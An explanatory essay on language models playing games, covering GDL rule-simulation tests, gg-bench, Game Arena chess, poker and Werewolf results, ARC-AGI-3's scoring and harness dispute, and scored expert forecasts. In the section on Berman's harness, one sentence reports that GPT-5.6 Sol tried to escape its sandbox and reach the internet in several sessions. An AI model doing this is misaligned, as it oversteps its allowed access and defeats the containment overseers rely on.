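Timing was the weakest part. OpenAI modeled Universe on ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which error rates fell from 28% to 3% in six years. It gave no date for similar progress on Universe, but six years after the launch the state of the art was Gato, whose training on dozens of Atari games did not help it learn Boxing. An agent that can finish Cyberpunk 2077 came ten years after Universe.

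## Language models given the rules of an unfamiliar game

SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 learned to control games from recordings of people playing. A language model can also play through text alone. A researcher gives it the written rules and the current position, and it replies with a move. The Stanford competition gave programs this task in 2005. The developers of today's language models trained them to predict text, without such a contest in mind.

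A player has to work out which moves are legal and what each one does to the position, and then choose a good move. The Stanford players used a logic program to do the first job exactly and heuristics or simulated games to do the second, so even a weak player made legal moves. A language model does both jobs with one network, and a loss alone doesn't show which one went wrong.

### Simulating a game from its rules

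In February 2026, Maciej Świechowski, Adam Żychowski and Jacek Mańdziuk published *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, which tested how well models follow a game's rules rather than how well they play. They gave the models games written in GDL, the Stanford competition's logic language, and asked for positions and legal moves. An ordinary GDL program supplied the correct answers.

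They chose 35 games from a pool of 86 by looking for extremes, such as the games with the most facts in a position and the games on which models had done best or worst in a trial run. The averages therefore describe a deliberately mixed set and not a typical GDL game. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its smaller sibling Flash, plus two models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each one received the raw GDL with no English translation and had to reply with the answer alone. There were four tasks:

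1. *Next state.* Given a position and a move, write the position that follows.
2. *Legal moves.* Given a position, list every legal move.
3. *Five moves ahead.* Given only the rules and five moves, work out the starting position and write the position after the fifth move.
4. *Five moves of its own.* Choose five legal moves and write the position they lead to.

The researchers scored each answer in two ways. The strict score counts only answers that contain exactly the right facts. The lenient one, called the Jaccard index, measures overlap. If $Y$ is the correct set of facts and $Y'$ is the model's, it is

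$$\frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y \cup Y'|}.$$

Suppose X takes the centre in tic-tac-toe and the model predicts the next position correctly except that it leaves the centre blank. The predicted and correct positions each have ten facts, and they share nine of the eleven distinct facts between them. The overlap is therefore 9/11, or 82%, but the strict score is zero. The strict score is the better guide to play, because GDL builds each position from the one before, so a single wrong fact can make every later position wrong.

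| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, overlap | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact | Gemini 2.5 Flash, exact | GPT-OSS 120B, exact | Llama 3.3 70B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 99.5% | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| Legal moves | 96.3% | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Five moves ahead | 86.5% | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five moves of its own | 80.8% | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Listing the legal moves was harder than applying a move, and in chess the gap was large. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the next chess position exactly right 85% of the time but the full list of legal moves only 15% of the time, even though its lists overlapped with the correct ones by 78%. To find the next position, a model applies one given move. To list the legal moves, it has to consider every piece and check whether each candidate move would leave the king in check. If a position has 30 legal moves and a model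 judges each one correctly 95% of the time, it will get the whole list right only about 21% of the time.

Errors also build up over time. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got each step right 95.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would be right after five steps about 80% of the time. The actual figure was 73.4%. Part of the shortfall came from formatting errors rather than reasoning. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30% of the five-move positions exactly right and its overlap score was also 30%, so every failed answer scored zero on both measures. Świechowski and colleagues found that it had repeatedly misplaced brackets, so their software couldn't read the answers. Flash got every position in that game right.

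Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse on games whose rules depend on other rules several layers down, while Flash tended to do worse on games with many rules. These correlations are moderate (−0.53 and −0.60) and come from only 35 games.

### Rules with meaningless names

A model might do well at chess because it has read thousands of chess books rather than because it can apply the rules in front of it. To test for this, the researchers changed the names in every game and repeated the five-move task. They kept GDL's keywords but replaced all other names with random strings, numbered placeholders or unrelated words, so `cell` became `AoinIj6`, `term12` or `openvessel`.

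| Names in the rules | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed above 50%. It should have collapsed if the model had relied mainly on recall, so the model was mostly working from the written rules. Unrelated words lowered accuracy the most, probably because their ordinary meanings interfered with their meanings in the game.

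Names still helped a lot. When numbered placeholders replaced them, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 percentage points of accuracy after one move and 18 after ten. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall drop mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS, which lost at least three-quarters of its accuracy.

The test doesn't rule out recall completely. Renaming leaves the structure of a game intact, so a model could still recognise chess from an eight-by-eight board with six kinds of piece. The game descriptions also came from public websites, so the models may have seen them in training.

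The Stanford organisers also scrambled names, but this did not affect a logic program's accuracy because the program never used their meanings. The game-playing programs of 2005 were therefore better at pure rule-following than a leading language model of 2025.

### Rules the models filled in

Some of the models' mistakes came from following common sense instead of the written rules. In a game called farmers, the GDL description lacks two rules that a person would expect. A player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they were holding, because no rule carries those goods over to the next position. The models generated positions as if the missing rules were there, and the strict score marked them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing rules when the researchers asked whether the description contained mistakes, but while simulating the game, it filled them in without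 mentioning it.

Something similar happened in two small versions of checkers. Their starting positions list the white squares as well as the black ones, but no rule carries the white squares forward, so a correct simulator drops them after the first move. The models often kept these squares. The models also proposed diagonal moves in battlebrushes, where pieces can move only up, down, left or right.

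Faulty descriptions are a known problem in general game playing. *Repairing General Game Descriptions* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) presents software that finds the smallest change to a game's rules that gives it a required property, such as every player always having a legal move. A person states the property and can review the proposed change before accepting it. When a language model silently repairs a rule, nobody can review the change first. The repair is often what the author wanted, which makes the habit useful in everyday work but harder to notice when an odd-looking rule was intentional.

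### New games written by a language model

Another way to rule out recall is to use games that nobody has played. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 model write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, along with a program to run each one. They discarded games that crashed, never ended or failed other checks, and kept 126 as a collection called gg-bench.

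In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. Each number adds its value to the player's score, but if it isn't prime, the opponent scores the sum of its factors.

The opponent in each game was a neural network trained by self-play for up to a million steps. It simulated 100 games before every move. To make sure it was beatable, the researchers compared versions of the network from different stages of training, kept only the games in which one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the losing version as the opponent. The stronger versions won 91% of the time on average.

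Each language model received the rules, the position and a list of legal moves, and played every game 30 times. Ordinary language models rarely won. Llama 3.3 70B won 7.4% of its games, GPT-4o 8.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%. Reasoning models did much better, with o3-mini winning 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%.

Because the models chose from a list of legal moves, these scores mostly measure how well they played, not whether they could follow the rules. Very few of GPT-4o's failures came from invalid moves. The opponents had also practised each game at length, while the models had only read about it, so winning a third of the games is more impressive than it sounds. The gain from reasoning is too large to be explained by the choice of games, and recall can't easily explain it because the games are new.

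The collection has weaknesses. The margins of error for the reasoning models are 5 to 6 percentage points, too wide to rank them. The model o1 may also have had an advantage in games it wrote itself. The checks favoured games that are easy to program. Number games rose from 20% of the original set to 37% of the final one, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. Verma and colleagues played ten of the games and found that the programs all matched their rulebooks, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

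The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would very likely win more often.

### Illegal moves in chess

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025 as a place for language models to play each other. It began with a chess exhibition among eight models. According to the news site Chessdom, the models had no tools and no software to check their moves, and OpenAI's o3 won. According to Google's launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the official ranking would come from a larger event in which every model played every other many times.

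*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. Its record therefore tells us little about how well it chose among legal moves.

Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Flash write a program to check its own moves. Flash drafts the code and tries it in the game. When the game rejects a move, Flash receives the error and revises the code. This took fewer than ten rounds in more than half of the 32 games they examined most closely, but chess took 64. During a match, Flash proposes a move, the code checks it, and Flash tries again if the code rejects it.

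The finished programs let no illegal moves through in tests on 145 text games. In 16 two-player games, Flash with its checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without a checker.

The test counted illegal moves that got through, so it wouldn't reveal a checker that also blocked some legal ones. Flash also needed trial and error for each new game, whereas a GDL player gets exact rules it can use at once. Even so, the result is strong evidence that Flash was a better player than its record suggested. The approach also returns to the Stanford players' division of labour, in which code enforces the rules and something else picks the move.

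Li and colleagues went further and had a language model write the search program that picks the moves as well.

### Game Arena in 2026

Google's next models made far fewer illegal moves. In February, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top two places in chess, and that Game Arena was adding poker and Werewolf. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives the full results of matches among February's leading models.

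In chess, each model receives the position and all earlier moves but no list of legal moves. If it tries an illegal move, the software reports only that the move is invalid. After four failed attempts, the model loses the game. The two Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. Only 10–20% of the weaker models' retries typically came in the first half of a game, probably because these models had memorised standard openings. A common mistake was to leave the king in check.

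Following the rules well didn't guarantee a higher rating. GPT-5.2 generally attempted fewer illegal moves than o3, but o3 was rated slightly higher, by a difference within the margin of error.

Poker and Werewolf add hidden information. In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. They played each deal twice, with the seats and cards swapped, which removes much of the luck. The models saw each other's cards after every hand so they could learn their opponent's habits. A model's score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) it wins per 100 hands.

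Werewolf has eight players who talk in ordinary language. Two are secretly werewolves and choose a victim each night, and each day everybody votes on whom to expel. Some of the others have special roles, such as the seer, who learns one player's role each night. The rating, based on about 31,000 games, is meant to separate a model's skill from the luck of its role. A higher rating is better.

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (rating) |
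|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

The chess ratings put the weakest model at zero, so they aren't comparable with human ratings. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 392 points above GPT-5.2, which means it would score about 90% against GPT-5.2.

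The models' ranking changes a lot from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where it played too cautiously. It folded its big blind to 44% of opening raises, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom in chess but made a steady profit in poker.

One player's poker winnings are another's losses, so a high score can come from beating weak opponents. GPT-5 mini accounted for about two-thirds of all the losses in the table. Grok 4 came third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and much of its score came from big wins over weak ones. The scores also don't show how far the models are from expert play. Specialised programs were already beating top professionals at this form of poker in 2017.

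Google runs Game Arena and enters its own models in it. The team adjusted the Werewolf rules using games in which Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats, until the villagers' share of wins fell from 73% to 57%. Gemini 3 Pro then came first, and this tuning might have favoured it slightly. However, the team published its software and game records, and the poker results were not flattering to Google.

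Running every pairing this many times is expensive, and new models appear before the results are ready. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system for ten games that plays more matches between models whose order is still uncertain. Excluding two team games for which the system overstated its savings, it needed about 62% fewer matches. It also combines the results into one ranking that gives each kind of game equal weight. A model can be first in chess and eighth in poker, so its overall place depends heavily on which games the designers include.

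Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family, have replaced most of those in the table. The best rarely attempt an illegal chess move and play about as well as a strong club player, but still far worse than a chess engine.

### What the written-rules task predicted

The Stanford competition's premise about capability was correct. A general system can now read the rules of an unfamiliar game and play it, although a logic program still gives the best results on exact simulation.

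General game playing's methods for choosing moves contributed little to language models' ability to play unfamiliar games, which came from training on text. The field's use of exact code to enforce the rules has remained more relevant, as Flash's checker shows. The competition's testing methods are also still in use. gg-bench uses unseen games, and the renaming test repeats the organisers' precaution against prior knowledge.

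Timing is the weakest of the four. In 2005 nobody had a good reason to expect the ability to come from language models twenty years later. Failure rates measured on one generation of models are also a poor guide to the next. Illegal moves were the main cause of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses but were rare in Gemini 3 Flash about half a year later.

All of these tests supply the rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover them.

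## ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the keys do, how the game works and what counts as winning. In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson anticipated play without stated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI tests and competitions, released these games in March 2026. Their designer, François Chollet, had published the reasoning behind them in 2019.

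### Skill and what it costs

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on the knowledge people build into a program and the practice it gets, as well as its ability to handle situations it hasn't met. With enough built-in knowledge and practice, a program can play a fixed game superbly with very little of that ability. Deep Blue had grandmasters' advice, and AlphaZero had 44 million practice games of chess. We can't tell from either program's victories how well it would play a game its developers hadn't prepared it for.

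Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knew and how much practice it had. Agent57 needed about 41 years of play to pass the human baseline on Skiing. A person who reaches the same score in an afternoon is far more intelligent by this definition, even if the program later plays better.

One objection is that people who use AI mostly care about skill, however a program got it. This holds only for tasks that developers can foresee and collect data for, such as reading X-rays, and Chollet is interested in the others. A harder problem is that nobody can list everything a language model knows. Chollet's answer was a test that requires only what nearly everyone knows, such as that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals.

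The first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), used static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) made the puzzles harder. Models may have gained skill through practice here too. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that a developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. As evidence that models knew the puzzles well, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

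### Learning a game from the screen

Each ARC-AGI-3 screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that an AI player receives the colours as numbers from 0 to 15. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers avoided letters, digits, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

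One of the public games has the code ls20 and the informal name Locksmith. It shows a maze from above, and a new player might learn it in this order:

1. *Press the keys.* A small block moves up, down, left or right, so it is probably the player. Some areas stop it, so they are probably walls.
2. *Watch for side effects.* A bar on the screen shrinks with each move. When it runs out, the player loses one of three lives and starts again.
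3. *Look for a goal.* One tile in the maze contains a pattern, and a similar pattern sits in a corner of the screen. Walking into the tile achieves nothing while the two differ.
4. *Find out what changes the pattern.* Touching another tile rotates the pattern in the corner.
5. *Put it together.* The player rotates the pattern until it matches, walks into the first tile before the bar runs out, and finishes the level.

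The player has to infer that the corner pattern is a key and the tile is a lock. According to the technical report, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. The foundation generally required later levels to be much harder to win by luck.

Early language models often didn't reach the second step. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a model would take the game for a familiar one, such as Pac-Man, and fail to revise that assumption. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found recurring reasoning errors. Both models scored below 1%.

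To check that the games were fair, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

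### The score

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline $h$. If the agent completes the level in $a$ actions, it scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

The technical report's formula also squares the 1.15 cap, but its text gives 115% as the maximum score for a level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but testers stop a model after five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

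The levels of a game count in proportion to their number, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%.$$

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 in this example. The final score is the average over all the games.

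The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so it is more demanding than it looks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score measures only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It counts actions in the game, but not the model's prior knowledge, its training or the computing it does between moves. A model's score doesn't drop if it thinks for an hour or runs a thousand lines of code before pressing a key.

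### From 0.51% to 99.9% in six months

The 25 public games are easier than the rest. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It calls the 55 games semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers for testing, which carries a small risk of leaks. The table shows scores on these games in 2026. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's reasoning between moves.

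| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

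The March score of 0.51% is close to zero. Finishing only the first level of a six-level game at human speed earns 1/21, or 4.8%, so a model could average 0.51% by doing that in about one game in ten and scoring zero in the rest.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for about $48,000 at the medium setting. The medium setting cost more because Astra needed many more moves.

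The models were better at reasoning in general, which could explain part of this fast rise, but developers may also have trained them on imitations of these games, and the foundation can't inspect their training data. By Chollet's argument, skill gained from thousands of imitation games would again come from training data rather than an ability to generalize. Keeping the private games unlike the public ones reduces the benefit of such training, but can't rule out its influence.

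### What the standard harness threw away

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. It found two causes in the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

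A full screen has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold about 42 screens. People need around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the public game vc33. Even if a model played as efficiently, the level's first screens would no longer fit in those characters by the time it finished.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't report how much each setting contributed, and it had an interest in a higher score. But the explanation is plausible, and Astra's later scores under the two harnesses support it.

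NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had built to speed up code on graphics chips. AVO has a memory that lasts for the whole task, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. The combined system completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, compared with 30% for the model alone.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the 30% appears to be the verified score on the semi-private games, which are harder. The public games had also been available for months, so they may have been in Opus 5's training data. Rodionov (2026) gives the same warning about his own results on the public games in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*.

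Most of the gain doesn't seem to need anything as elaborate as AVO. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) that the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 only Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), a command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. Opus 5 completed 24 of the 25 public games on the first attempt and scored 96.2%, for $540.

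GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% with Berman's set-up, run with OpenAI's Codex software instead of Claude Code. It had scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning, so files and code probably helped it at least as much as retained reasoning did. However, the two experiments used different settings, and Sol tried to escape its sandbox and reach the internet in 7 of its 25 sessions with Berman's software.

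A harness can't help a weak model much. In May, the foundation tested OpenClaw, a general agent system with memory and code tools. It scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

### Is the harness part of the agent?

The foundation's official position is that a harness can bring in human intelligence. People tested at its centre get no briefing or special tools, so it holds that models shouldn't either. To show how little a public score can mean, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

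The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The foundation nevertheless concludes that harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

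OpenAI replies that benchmarks never measure a model in isolation. It trains its models to reason before acting, with access to their earlier reasoning, and sells them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. In its view, discarding the reasoning unfairly handicaps the model, whereas people in the testing centre can remember their plans from one key press to the next.

OpenAI has the better case on memory, because neither of its settings contains any information about grids, keys or puzzles, and both are useful in ordinary work. The foundation has partly accepted this, since it now reports scores with the provider's harness too. But outsiders can't see a provider's stored reasoning, so they can't easily tell what the model carried forward.

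The foundation's case is much stronger for harnesses that people tune to the games. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* describes a study of 2,025 evaluations in which language models rewrote harnesses to do better on a set of development games. On held-out games, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 7.4, so the true gain could well be zero.

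The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The technical report points out that asking a model to reason step by step began as a technique outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too.

### The December competition

The ARC Prize competition avoids some of these problems by running every entry itself. Contestants submit software, which plays unseen games on one graphics processor for up to nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that entries have no network access, so they cannot call a commercial model.

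The foundation announced the results on 4 December. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa's score was higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness, although Astra is a much stronger model. Contestants designed their systems for this test and played different games from Astra, so the comparison mostly shows how much preparation can help a smaller model.

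Tufa Labs had also won a small preview contest in 2025, with a score of 12.58%. Its entry, StochasticGoose, trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried many of them without modelling a goal. The team told Tim Scarfe in an interview that this approach performed far worse once the organisers began counting actions. Go-Explore had beaten Montezuma's Revenge with a far more careful version of the same idea, but it also needed practically unlimited moves.

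*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. The agent uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder cut down and compressed to fit on one processor. It tests each guess about the rules with a short burst of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and scripts worth reusing to files, which remain available when its working memory fills up. The network is not trained on the test games.

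This system scored 75.56 on the leaderboard shown during the contest. Frieder credits many small choices rather than any one component, so it is hard to tell how much the rule files contributed.

### Rules the agents write for themselves

Some successful agents write down rules, which is the most striking link with the Stanford competition. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for recording the position and planning moves.

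Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research and two universities, makes this compulsory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, divide the job into two parts. In *state grounding*, the model decides which cells form an object and which properties matter. In *mechanism discovery*, it writes a program that computes how those properties change after each action. For Locksmith, a first attempt might look like this:

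```
def step(state, key):
    target = neighbour(state.block, key)
    if target in state.walls:
        return state
    state.block = target
    if target == state.rotator:
        state.pattern = rotate(state.pattern)
    return state
```

The agent runs the program on the moves it has already made and compares the predicted screens with the real ones. This version would get the shrinking bar wrong, so the agent would add a line that shortens the bar after each move. It would also have to check whether bumping into a wall uses energy, because `step` returns early in that case. Once the predictions match, the agent can plan inside the program, where mistakes don't use up any actions in the game.

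Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the total. ARC Prize hasn't verified either score.

State grounding may be the harder part. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, decides how well agents do. The foundation disagrees because the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in the TR87 variant without changing the screen format. But this result doesn't settle the question, because the harness let the model run Python code on its records, and code can pick out objects that are hard to see in 4,096 numbers.

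A complete simulator isn't always necessary. In Berman's run, Opus 5 wrote 269 programs without being told to. It wrote code to read the screen for all 25 games and search functions for 23, but working simulators for only 9.

Like the Stanford competition's GDL descriptions, these programs let a player compute the result of a move without making it. But a person wrote each GDL description before the match, and it was necessarily correct because it defined the game. An ARC-AGI-3 agent writes its rules during play, and they are only a hypothesis. If it has never touched a certain tile, its program contains either a guess about that tile or nothing.

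The agent also has to invent the vocabulary for describing the game. A GDL author had already decided that a position consists of cells, marks and turns, and the player only had to use those facts. Because GDL depended on such an author, it stayed confined to games. An agent that can write its own description doesn't need that author, at least in small worlds where it can easily test its guesses.

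### What it predicted

The spring results were a poor guide to capability. The scores below 1% came from March's models running in a harness that discarded their reasoning, and they were out of date within six months. The autumn scores are good evidence that agents can now learn the rules and goal of a small, turn-based world by experimenting. They are weaker evidence of how agents would do in jobs where other people react, mistakes are permanent and success takes weeks to judge.

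The benchmark looks promising as a source of methods. Keeping reasoning, writing notes and testing guesses with code were already useful outside games, and the games showed how much an agent loses without them. Having agents write a full simulator is less certain to last, because Opus 5 usually managed without one.

The testing method will probably stay in use after these games are replaced. Comparing a system's action count with that of first-time players stopped brute-force search from winning, and scores on the private games were more credible than scores on the public ones. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal.

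The benchmark was almost no help in predicting when models would saturate it. The technical report, dated April 2026, described ARC-AGI-3 as the only general test of agents that models hadn't yet saturated. By September a model had scored 99.9% on it.

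## Forecasts about games made in advance

Judging a demonstration by what came after it is prone to hindsight bias. A forecast made beforehand is a fairer test because the forecaster couldn't have known the outcome. Only a few forecasts about games are specific enough to score.

### "Really general game playing"

In June 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson ended their review of the Stanford competition with variations that researchers might take up next. In *inductive* general game playing, players have to work out the rules from examples of games. Research on this had already begun, including a 2012 paper on learning the rules of simplified board games by watching them. "Really general game playing" went further. The agent starts with only a description of its sensors and effectors (what it can perceive and do) and a utility meter, which it has to keep as high as it can. Genesereth and Björnsson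 judged that this was "not likely to be worked on soon", though some students had tried approaches that might apply.

The first DQN paper appeared that December, and its agent closely fits the description. The agent's sensor is the screen, its effectors are the joystick and button, and its utility meter is the score. The forecast was arguably out of date when it was printed, because Bellemare and colleagues had already given learning agents the same task in 2012.

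The main difference is how much practice an agent gets before it is scored. Genesereth and Björnsson described an agent that has to function in a world it knows nothing about, which suggests doing well while still learning how that world works. DQN could lose any number of games over 10 million frames of training before anyone measured its score. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Genesereth and Björnsson's description because every action counts from the start, and it is harsher because it shows no running score.

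The predicted order was also wrong. The forecasts presented learning from raw sensors as a step beyond inducing rules from examples, but a network learned to play well from the screen without producing explicit rules. General agents that write down a game's rules after watching how it behaves came more than a decade later.

### The 2016 expert survey

The best collection of dated forecasts is in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. For each of 32 milestones, a random subset of respondents estimated when it would become *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

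Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The group's forecast is the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

Seven of the milestones involve playing games well. The table counts the forecasts from June 2016. The two dates in the last column come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The unmet milestones come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk.

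| Milestone | Respondents | 50% forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 39 | June 2019 | Not met by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | January 2020 | July 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 24 | June 2022 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 33 | January 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
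| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | March 2025 | March 2020 |
| Match a novice at a random computer game after 10 minutes of play | 44 | October 2028 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 42 | January 2034 | Not met by 2023 |

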